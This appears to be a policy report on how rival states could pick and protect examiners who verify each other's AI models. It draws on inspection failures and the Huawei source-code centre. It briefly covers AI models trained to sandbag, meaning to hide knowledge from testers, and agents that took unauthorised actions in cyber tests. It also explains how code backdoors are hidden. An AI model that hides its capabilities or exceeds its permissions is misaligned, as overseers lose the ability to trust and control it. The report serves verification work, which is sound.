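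The article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, because Australia is a US ally. It therefore recommends that Australia contribute to a multilateral body, a much smaller role than sole examiner. This leaves open which country could do better. A state with no ties to either power would be easier to accept, but it might have few people able to do the work.

The argument about incentives is also incomplete. A country without an advanced model may have less reason to favour a company, but it could gain more than anyone from stealing a model.

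A more common reply is that the companies and states under inspection have the necessary expertise. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that frontier companies hold much of it, which is why California's AI law lets them design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and report a common belief that only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that someone who checks an AI system's capabilities needs to be as capable as the people who made it, whereas a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without matching the people who built them.

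This is too strong as a general rule. The engineers who re-run State B's sampled requests need to be competent but not brilliant, and anyone with the answer key can mark State A's weapons test. The hard part is noticing sandbagging, where State B has trained the model to hide what it knows, and experience training models helps a great deal with that.

State A's specialists can write the questions and help design the program beforehand without seeing State B's weights. Examiners from a third state can then run the check, and they need only enough skill to recognise when something looks wrong.

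*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes using human assessors only for cases that automatic tests cannot settle. The assessors would see only the material the prover had agreed to show, and would report each judgement as a single bit. Afterwards, they might be barred for some years from working for any state or major AI company. The ban would protect the prover, but it would deter many of the few hundred people best able to do the job.

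### National institutes and private auditors

National AI safety institutes already have some of the skill needed to check models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. But each institute belongs to its government. If State A's institute examines State B's model, a rival is in effect inspecting State B. If State B's institute instead examines State B's companies and passes on the result, the check is indirect, and State A has to trust that institute.

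Peer review could make the second arrangement more credible. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, sends experts from its member countries to assess other members. A group from several countries could likewise inspect State B's institute, including its methods and a sample of its past work, without examining each model.

The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, are not ready for this. According to Asia Society, a US executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and incomplete, and agencies are competing over it. In China, several ministries, the security services and the military all have a stake, and no body has clear authority to judge the risks of advanced models. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for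 U.S.–China Cooperation* adds that the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that the international network of institutes later dropped "safety" from its name. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* had expressed the hope that this network might grow into an international agency with inspectors.

Private auditors could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that a neutral body set standards for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and that authorised auditors test models against those standards before release. The United States could bar websites and cloud companies from hosting foreign open models that had not passed. This might work well for commercial products, but a private auditor's legal position is too weak for checking a secret military model. Its authority comes from a contract,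 and a court or security agency in its home country may be able to demand its files, whereas staff of an international agency usually have legal immunity for their official work. Who pays the auditor is also a problem.

### What Chinese authors want from an examiner

It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept American certification. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in the commentary *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong complains that American institutions write most of the standards, and that access to the strongest models depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. But Dong also concedes Washington's point that a safety pledge means little without outside verification.

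Dong proposes something closer to a joint body than to an existing foreign one. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat, and the checks would continue after a model's release. Dong argues that trust does not have to come first, because Cold War arms control began without it. If Dong is right, the long reconciliation that preceded ABACC was helpful but not essential.

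Other Chinese institutions expect less. A paper from CISS, Dong's research centre at Tsinghua, describes mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities as difficult to achieve in the near term. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, a Fudan University commentary described the summit's value as a shared understanding of bottom lines and continued dialogue, without immediate breakthroughs. Shih and co-authors, some of them Chinese scholars, discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. These scholars' views do not commit the Chinese government.

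American think tanks are similarly cautious. Brookings warns against treating the new official dialogue as an arms-control negotiation, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours limited exchanges about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. These exchanges could show each government which of the other's experts it can work with, though they would not produce an inspectorate.

### The candidates compared

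The ratings below are judgements, and the speeds assume that both governments want the arrangement to succeed.

| Examiner | Skill | Independence | Access to secrets | Legal standing | Speed | Acceptable to Washington and Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival inspectors | High | None | Very wide unless a machine limits it | Needs an agreement between the two states | Months | For chip counts, perhaps; for weights, no |
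| Joint two-state body | High | Each side offsets the other | Whatever its rules allow; both capitals may see the records | Strong if a treaty creates it | One to three years | The likeliest, if it treats both alike |
| International agency | Has to recruit it | Fairly high, though hosts can reject inspectors | Narrow, under confidentiality rules | Strongest | Years or decades | Perhaps later |
| Third state | Often limited | No company to favour, but alliances matter | Narrow, under an agreement with both | Moderate | One to three years | Few candidates; better as one contributor among several |
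| National institute | High in a few countries | Answers to its own government | Often good at home, poor abroad | Unsettled in both countries | Already at work in some countries | At home, with foreign peer review |
| Private auditor | Varies | Depends on who pays | Set by contract | Weak | Months | For commercial models |

Every candidate in the table has at least one weakness, but the weaknesses differ, so a combination can do better than any single candidate. The best fit for State A and State B is probably a joint commission with equal votes that hires examiners from third states and has a machine check the most sensitive material.

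### Picking an examiner for State A and State B

1. **Divide the work by the secrets it exposes.** Re-running the sampled requests involves State B's weights and its users' messages. The weapons test involves the weights and State A's questions. A machine should handle these wherever it can, and the commission should list what a person would still have to see, such as a sample of the questions to confirm that they fit the agreed subject.

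2. **Agree on who is ineligible before discussing names.** The states might exclude their own citizens, anyone who has worked for a leading AI company in the past three years, and officials of either state's military allies. If these rules leave too few skilled people, the states can relax one and apply it equally to both sides.

3. **Nominate and strike.** Each state proposes 12 people from third countries and may reject 8 of the 24 without giving reasons. At least 8 will remain. If each state uses all its rejections on the other's nominees, 4 from each list survive, and the commission draws 2 from each by lot. After that, as under the chemical convention, neither state may remove a member of the team once a check has been announced.

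4. **Test the examiners on a model that is not secret.** The commission takes ten copies of an openly available model and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to retrain it to hide some of its knowledge. The candidates have to say which copies have been altered. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Both states can watch, and a team that does badly needs better tools or different members.

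5. **Settle the law.** A written agreement should protect the examiners from prosecution and from demands for their notes, set penalties for leaks, and limit their later employment. The country that hosts the work has to sign it too.

6. **Stop the inspected state from blocking the check.** Routine checks should follow a fixed calendar without a vote. Each state should also have the right to a few extra checks a year that the other cannot refuse, within the agreed limit on what the answers disclose.

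7. **Narrow the claim if no examiner is acceptable.** State B might refuse to let any outsider work near its weights but accept people who count its chips and collect its hash commitments. State A would then have evidence about how much computing State B has and whether its records have changed, but none about what the model knows of weapons.

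## How intermediaries are compromised or captured, and what prevents it

An examiner whom both states accept can still fail them. Examiners may leak what they see, spy for one side, lack the skill to notice a violation, or go easy on whoever pays them.

### Leaking the test

The verifier's secrets can leak as well as the prover's. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, picks a sample of each firm's audits every year and keeps the list secret so that the firm cannot tidy up those files before the inspection. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former employees of the board gave such lists to KPMG. One had just left the board for a job at KPMG, and another hoped to work there. KPMG staff then reviewed the audits on the lists again.

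The scheme ended when a KPMG partner who had received a tip-off reported it. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for using the lists and for cheating in staff exams. State B would similarly gain from an early look at State A's weapons questions. Limits on the examiners' later employment would make a leak less tempting. Keeping the questions encrypted until they are inside the sealed machine would be safer still, because the examiners would have no list to leak.

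### Spying under cover of neutrality

In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed its experts from governments. When Iraq hid weapons and documents, UNSCOM turned to national intelligence services for help, and its leaders approved some eavesdropping on the Iraqi units hiding them. But according to a Washington Post investigation in March 1999, American technicians also hid listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. The United States used the equipment for nearly three years to intercept Iraqi military communications.

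UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq admitted no UN weapons inspectors again until November 2002. The bombing alone might have ended the inspections, but the disclosures supported Iraq's old complaint about spies and helped bring about the end of UNSCOM. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff so that their own governments no longer paid them. That addressed the risk from the inspectors themselves, but the listening equipment had arrived inside a system that Iraq had agreed to admit. State B would therefore need to examine everything the inspectors bring, including anything they add later.

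Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments, many of which saw a neutral country as a safe place to buy them. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and had it build machines whose encryption they could break. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

Many governments kept using Crypto AG's encryption machines despite early warnings that they were compromised. Iran jailed one of the company's salesmen for nine months in 1992, and the Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the company had rigged its machines. Proof came in February 2020, when The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published accounts based on internal histories from the CIA and Germany's BND. By then, customers had exposed decades of secret messages. The Soviet Union and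 China had never bought the machines.

Crypto AG supplied equipment rather than examining anyone, but State A and State B would depend on a supplier much as Crypto AG's customers did. An examiner or a sealed machine from a third state might have a hidden owner. Both states should trace who owns and funds each supplier and take apart machines picked at random from the batch, though taking them apart would not by itself rule out weaknesses inside the chips.

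An inspectorate can also lose access even if no one has proved that it spied. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. Iranian media also alleged that the agency had passed on the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. They cited documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel.

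The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, replied that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war, and that its contents were not new. Days after the attack, he had said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was writing what Israel told it to. No independent body had authenticated the documents. Iran nevertheless suspended cooperation by law at the start of July, and the inspectors left the country within days.

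Grossi was in a weak position because an organisation can hardly prove that none of its staff ever passed on a name. But if the intermediary is a machine, both states can keep a copy of every message it sends, and State B can check an accusation against that record. The nearest equivalent for people is to give each examiner a slightly different version of any document they have to read, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source.

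### Missing what is there

The American financier Bernard Madoff defrauded clients for decades by sending them statements of trades he had never made. During that time, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined or investigated his business five times. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received detailed warnings but sent inexperienced staff, who spent their time on the wrong questions and accepted implausible answers. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that would have held the shares. He later said he had expected them to call the clearing house that Monday and discover the fraud. It came to light only in December 2008, when Madoff confessed to his sons as the money ran out. By then, clients had paid in roughly $17 billion more than they had withdrawn.

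The SEC's staff could have caught Madoff by simply comparing his records with somebody else's, but they relied on the ones he had written himself. State A's examiners could make the same mistake by relying only on State B's own logs of what its servers did. They can compare those logs with the commitments the servers issued and a count of the chips in the building.

Commercial testers of AI models also see gaps in the usual tests. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who complains that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out how often a model creates software vulnerabilities, or how much its answers vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it has an interest in finding others incomplete. But leaving out this variation would matter to State A, since a model whose answers vary could score below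 20 on one run and above it on the next.

### Going easy on whoever pays

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

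The researchers assigned auditors at random to the plants in the reformed group. They paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

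Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported soot and dust from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the colleges found it above the limit at 59%. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found 19%. Many auditors had probably not measured anything. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

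Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limits than the colleges did. The reforms cut this gap to about 5 points. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of the soot readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

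Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired it, so the difference did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Gujarat's regulator already recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. These usual safeguards did little because nobody repeated the measurements. An auditor who had to leave one plant after three years still needed a reputation for leniency to be hired by the next.

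Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors who were paid more could still take bribes if nobody repeated their measurements. Even with repeat measurements, auditors would still compete for the plants' business unless they were assigned at random. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to other industries.

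Two differences between the Gujarat case and AI seem most important. A second team can repeat a chimney reading, whereas whether a company's safety controls work is a matter of judgement. The Gujarat regulator also punished offenders, sometimes by cutting off their electricity, so plants had a reason to care about an honest report.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord with Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside assessment, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. In the third layer, each company commits to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as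 quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. It originally had no dates, but the companies set some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that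 the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These dates allow the companies to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards they will be audited against. An auditor might then help write those standards and later judge whether the company has met them. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat before the trial, and the reports go to its own board. None of the four layers requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work or publish the result.

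Audit firms have noticed the gaps, and they stand to profit from how governments fill them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and suggests accreditation as part of the answer. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, asks for rules that would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals. Both firms would benefit from rules that kept out newcomers, but the worry about price is sound, because competition in Gujarat pushed the audit fee below the cost of doing the work.

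The independence of evaluators is already in dispute. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives think existing testing groups are too close to the companies. Others respond that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to the work.

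Pooling fees would not settle this dispute, because the objection is about friendships, marriages and future jobs. Banning such ties outright would exclude too many skilled people. It seems more workable for evaluators to declare their ties beforehand and recuse themselves if they have a tie to the company being examined, and for a second team without that tie to repeat part of the work.

### Licences and levels of assurance

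Congress has not decided whether AI evaluators should need a licence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two federal proposals from early June 2026: a blueprint from OpenAI and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. In October, Politico published a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) concludes that California will have to strengthen its pool of evaluators. California's AI law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

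Licensing evaluators would set a minimum standard of competence and let the government punish dishonest ones by revoking their licences. It would also let the government decide who may criticise a company it favours, and might hand the market to large accounting firms that know little about AI models. The evidence from Gujarat counts against relying on licences alone, since all the auditors there were certified. Licensing would probably help most if someone also repeated a sample of the evaluators' work and could revoke licences based on the results.

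Because the word "audit" can describe almost anything, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much a reader may conclude from an audit. The first level covers audits of limited duration and access. The fourth involves continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and would suit an international treaty. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also wants auditors to examine a company's security, internal use of AI and safety decisions, as well as individual models.

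State A would need the fourth level, because it has to assume that State B may cheat. An American company could comply with the accord through a much weaker audit, so a favourable report would be of little use to a rival government.

### Safeguards in order of use

State A and State B would start with a **mixed team**, so that no result depends on people from one country or employer. Suppose the team has four examiners, each with a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A false verdict requires all four to be corrupt, and the chance of that is about 1 in 160,000. But a leak requires only one corrupt examiner, and the chance of having at least one is about 19%. Adding examiners therefore makes a false verdict less likely but a leak more likely. The states can avoid this trade-off only by giving the examiners very little to leak, which is the main reason to have a machine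 handle the weights and the questions.

**Rotation** has the same drawback. It stops examiners from becoming too friendly with their hosts, but if four new people joined every year for five years, the chance that at least one of the twenty was corrupt would rise to 64%. The states could instead keep the eight or so nominees whom neither side rejected as a standing pool, and draw a new team from it at short notice for each check. State B would then not know whom to bribe, and the number of people with access would stay fixed.

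Before the first check, both states should pay into a pooled fund that covers several years, so that neither can punish an unwelcome result by withholding money. The examiners' fee should be the same whatever they report and high enough to cover the full work. Inside one country, a regulator could collect a levy from AI companies and assign evaluators by lot from a qualified list. The Gujarat study only partly supports this, because the researchers raised the money for their pool themselves instead of collecting it from the plants.

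Examiners need a **right to publish** the result of a check without asking the state they examined. Desai makes a similar point about commercial audits, where a developer may press the evaluator to soften a finding or narrow the scope. For State B's model, the right should cover only the agreed wording, such as "Below 20", along with the date, the scope of the check and whether State B refused any access. Free text would be dangerous because a dishonest examiner could hide a secret in the choice of words. Both states should receive the notice at the same time.

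A second team should then carry out **duplicate checks** on a random fifth of the results, as was done for pollution readings in Gujarat, without the first team knowing which results will be checked. An examiner who falsified ten results would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping detection. Duplicate checks should work better for committed weights than for factory chimneys, because the weights stay fixed while pollution can change between visits. If the second team uses the same machine, settings and random numbers, repeating an honest check should give the same verdict and reveal nothing new.

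Duplicate checks will not expose a violation that both teams lack the skill to detect. To test that skill, the commission could occasionally submit a decoy model that it has secretly trained to break the rule and see whether the examiners report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and watches whether the inspector notices.

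**Penalties** come last because they depend on somebody detecting the offence. Suppose a bribe is worth *b* to an examiner, the chance of detection is *q*, and an examiner who is caught loses the bribe and pays a penalty *P*. Taking the bribe is a losing bet only if

*P* > *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

To deter bribery, the penalty has to exceed four times the bribe if the chance of detection is one in five, but only has to exceed the bribe if the chance is one in two. More duplicate checks can thus substitute for harsher punishment, which is useful when the examiners live in a third country whose courts may be slow to act.

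Fining individuals would not deter an intelligence service, which could pay almost any bribe. Fear of a penalty did not stop the United States from listening through UNSCOM's equipment, and the CIA faced no penalty over Crypto AG. To guard against a state, the two sides have to rely on inspecting the equipment and limiting what any examiner can see. They can also agree beforehand that if one of them is proven to have spied, its right to request checks is suspended while checks on it continue.

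## Inspecting a distrusted company's source code

From 2010, Britain ran an inspection much like the one State A wants. Examiners with high security clearance read the source code of Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied much of the country's telephone and broadband equipment, and reported to British intelligence. Source code is the text programmers write, which a compiler translates into a binary, the machine instructions a computer runs. The examiners found hundreds of flaws, but for years they could not show that the binaries running in British networks had been compiled from the code they read. In 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G.

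### Who ran the Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it and employed its staff. In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee thought such a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The committee wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

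Kim Darroch, then National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre and disagreed. His summary, the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), argues that only Huawei employees could be sure of seeing everything. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would make it harder to give outsiders access. GCHQ might also expose taxpayers to legal claims if it stood between Huawei and its customers.

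The government controlled who worked there instead. Examiners had to be British and pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. Vetting usually took about six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. GCHQ could use the vetting to veto anyone. After Darroch's review, GCHQ also led the appointment of senior staff. The centre's first head had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

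An Oversight Board began work in 2014, with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. Its other members came from Huawei, government departments and the phone companies BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed. GCHQ reviewed the centre's technical work, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

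The first audit found that Huawei's British management had been setting the examiners' bonuses and telling the centre's managers only afterwards. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* rated this a low risk and let the centre's managers review future bonuses. This looks like the conflict of interest that spoiled Gujarat's pollution audits, yet the centre later published damning findings about the company that paid it, probably because Huawei could not switch to a more lenient examiner. The examiners also needed GCHQ's clearance to keep their jobs, and GCHQ judged the quality of their work.

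### What the examiners could open and what they reported

The examiners could study Huawei's source code, take its equipment apart and question its engineers. They tested products individually and in replicas of the phone companies' networks. In 2018 they moved to a larger building. British security teams approved it for secret work, and Huawei approved it for storing all of its source code. State A and State B would likewise each need to approve a building that held both the weights and the test questions.

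When the examiners found a flaw, they told the government, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. They could delay giving Huawei the full details of a flaw serious enough to matter nationally, and did so in 2019.

The centre's output grew quickly, but the board's confidence fell.

| Year of work | Staff | Product evaluations | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
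| 2014 | 25 | 5 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | Not stated | 27 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | Limited assurance, with some minor improvements |
| 2020 | 39 | 24, during the pandemic | Specific flaws fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and its 2017 report both repeated the favourable conclusion of the first report. The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) changed that conclusion because the examiners could not trace the code they had read to the programs in the network, and because Huawei was relying on other companies' software that would soon go out of support.

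One such program was an old operating system in which every process shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could compromise them all. Its regular support would end in 2020, but Huawei had promised to support some products that used it beyond that date. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to fix.

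Huawei had also lost track of free software that it had copied into its products. A well-kept product might contain one current copy of OpenSSL, a widely used library of encryption code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes 4G base station software that contained 70 full copies of four OpenSSL versions and 304 partial copies of fourteen versions. A later release had only 6 full copies, but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

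The examiners also found code that looked safer than it was. Huawei's rules required programmers to copy data with functions that check whether it fits the space available, because an attacker can sometimes take over a machine by sending more data than fits. In places the code called a function with a safe name, but another line redefined that name to mean an unsafe one. In the binary, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions were unsafe. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

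Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This is a reasonable reading of such widespread carelessness, but a spy who wanted a back door could make it look like an ordinary mistake, and someone reviewing code with hundreds of ordinary mistakes would struggle to tell the difference. The board also could not say whether Huawei was unusually careless. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* suggests that the evaluation centre may have let Britain examine Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's, so there was little to compare it with.

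### Reproducible builds

Source code reaches a telephone network in four steps:

1. Huawei's programmers write the code.
2. A build system adds software from other suppliers and compiles everything into a binary.
3. Huawei sends the binary to the phone companies.
4. The phone companies install it, and later install patches that change it.

The examiners in Banbury read the code from step 1. A dishonest supplier could give them clean code and add a back door at any later step, and even a careful reading of the code would not reveal it.

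The usual remedy is for the examiners to compile the code themselves and compare their binary with the supplier's. This works best with a reproducible build, in which anyone who uses the same source code, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The examiners can hash both files. If the hashes match, the supplier's binary came from code equivalent to what they read, provided the compiler didn't insert malicious code.

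Two builds of the same source code often fail to match even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, if the compiler writes the current date into every binary, a copy that Huawei compiles on Monday will differ by a few characters from one that the examiners compile on Tuesday, and the two hashes will look unrelated. Folder names, the order in which the compiler receives the files and the exact version of each tool can have the same effect.

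The examiners can find and explain a single difference, but among thousands, a malicious change could go unnoticed, and even a small one could do harm. On Intel-type processors, for example, the short instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. Changing that bit in the wrong place could make a login screen accept wrong passwords.

The compiler could also add a back door that doesn't appear in the source code. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles its own source code, it builds the same trick into the new compiler, so the source code of both the login program and the compiler can be clean. Examiners can guard against this by repeating the build with an independently written compiler, but that adds still more work.

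The examiners tried to match Huawei's source code to its binaries in 2011 but could not, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reports that Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have provided it since 2017. The examiners therefore worked from an incomplete copy for roughly the first six years. The board gave no sign that Huawei meant to deceive them, but a company that wanted to deceive them could have left out the same files.

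Even with the full code, the examiners had trouble with Huawei's build process. The virtual machines that compiled the software did not start clean, and many held leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were too old for their makers to support, and some could produce different binaries from the same code. By mid-2018 the examiners and Huawei had made one product build repeatably, but no British phone company could install that version because it depended on other software their networks lacked.

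By the end of 2019 the examiners had checked eight builds for "binary equivalence", which allowed small differences if somebody could explain them. Huawei still treated each match as a special project for Britain, and the board doubted that it would last. In 2019 the country's four mobile operators were using five different versions of the same 5G base station, each with large patches, so a match for one version did not verify the other four.

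Much of the difficulty came from Huawei's own practices. Volunteers on Debian, a free operating system, have made the great majority of its tens of thousands of software packages reproducible. State B could do the same for new software if it planned to from the start. But a matching build only means that the examiners have been reading the right code. As the board pointed out, it does not make the code good or secure.

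Someone must still confirm that the machine is running the approved binary. In Britain, the phone companies had the equipment and could check this themselves. State B owns the servers, so State A would need remote attestation. This only partly solves the problem, because State A would then have to trust the chip.

### Why Britain still excluded Huawei

After the bad reports of 2018 and 2019, the government restricted Huawei rather than banning it. In January 2020 it kept the company out of the sensitive core of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. It set those limits on the assumption that the centre would keep working. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), this compromise gave other European governments that were undecided about Huawei an argument that they might be able to manage the risk too, since America's closest intelligence partner thought it could.

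The NCSC (2020) explained why it would treat Huawei as a high-risk supplier, whatever the examiners found. A 2017 Chinese law could force the company to act against Britain, and the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on Britain and would continue to. Huawei also had a large share of the British market, its engineering was poor, and American sanctions threatened its supplies. Better code would have removed only the worry about engineering. Even if a product was clean, Beijing could order Huawei to add malicious code in the next update.

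On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from having its chip designs manufactured with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar tools, and that checking the redesigned products would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The centre would have to examine the tools too, and there were too few skilled people to expand it. The sanctions also blocked Huawei from sending some designs and binaries to its own examiners, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary. In November Huawei moved the centre into a separate company to avoid this restriction.

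On 14 July the UK government announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020, and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gives the sanctions as the reason. The US had also been pressing Britain for a ban, and on the same day Donald Trump took credit for persuading many countries not to use Huawei. The technical argument was serious, but it is hard to believe that it alone settled the matter.

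Inspection therefore affected British policy. It helped keep Huawei in the market for a decade, and the government learned enough about the existing equipment to leave it in place for seven more years. But inspection could not make the company trustworthy or protect the arrangement from a third country's decision. State A and State B should check whether their examiners' chips, software and test equipment depend on a country that could cut them off, and get any export licences they need before they start.

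The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* also records that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. In State B's case, the agreement itself should give State A that choice, because the inspected side could otherwise steer the examiners towards its best code.

### Kaspersky, Microsoft and TikTok

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offered to let outsiders inspect its source code after it had lost the US government's trust. In September 2017 the US government ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, fearing that Russia could use it to spy. Kaspersky announced a transparency programme the next month, opened its first inspection centre in Zurich in 2018, and later opened others around the world. Visitors could read the source code, compile it and compare the result with the public version, which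 was more than Huawei's examiners could do at the time.

The United States did not reverse its decision, and in June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of the software to anyone in the country. Its main objections were that Kaspersky was subject to Russian law and that its software had deep access to customers' computers. Antivirus programs also receive new instructions many times a day, so a visitor who approved one version could know little about the version running later that day. The centres may have reassured some customers elsewhere, but they could not resolve an objection to the company's home government.

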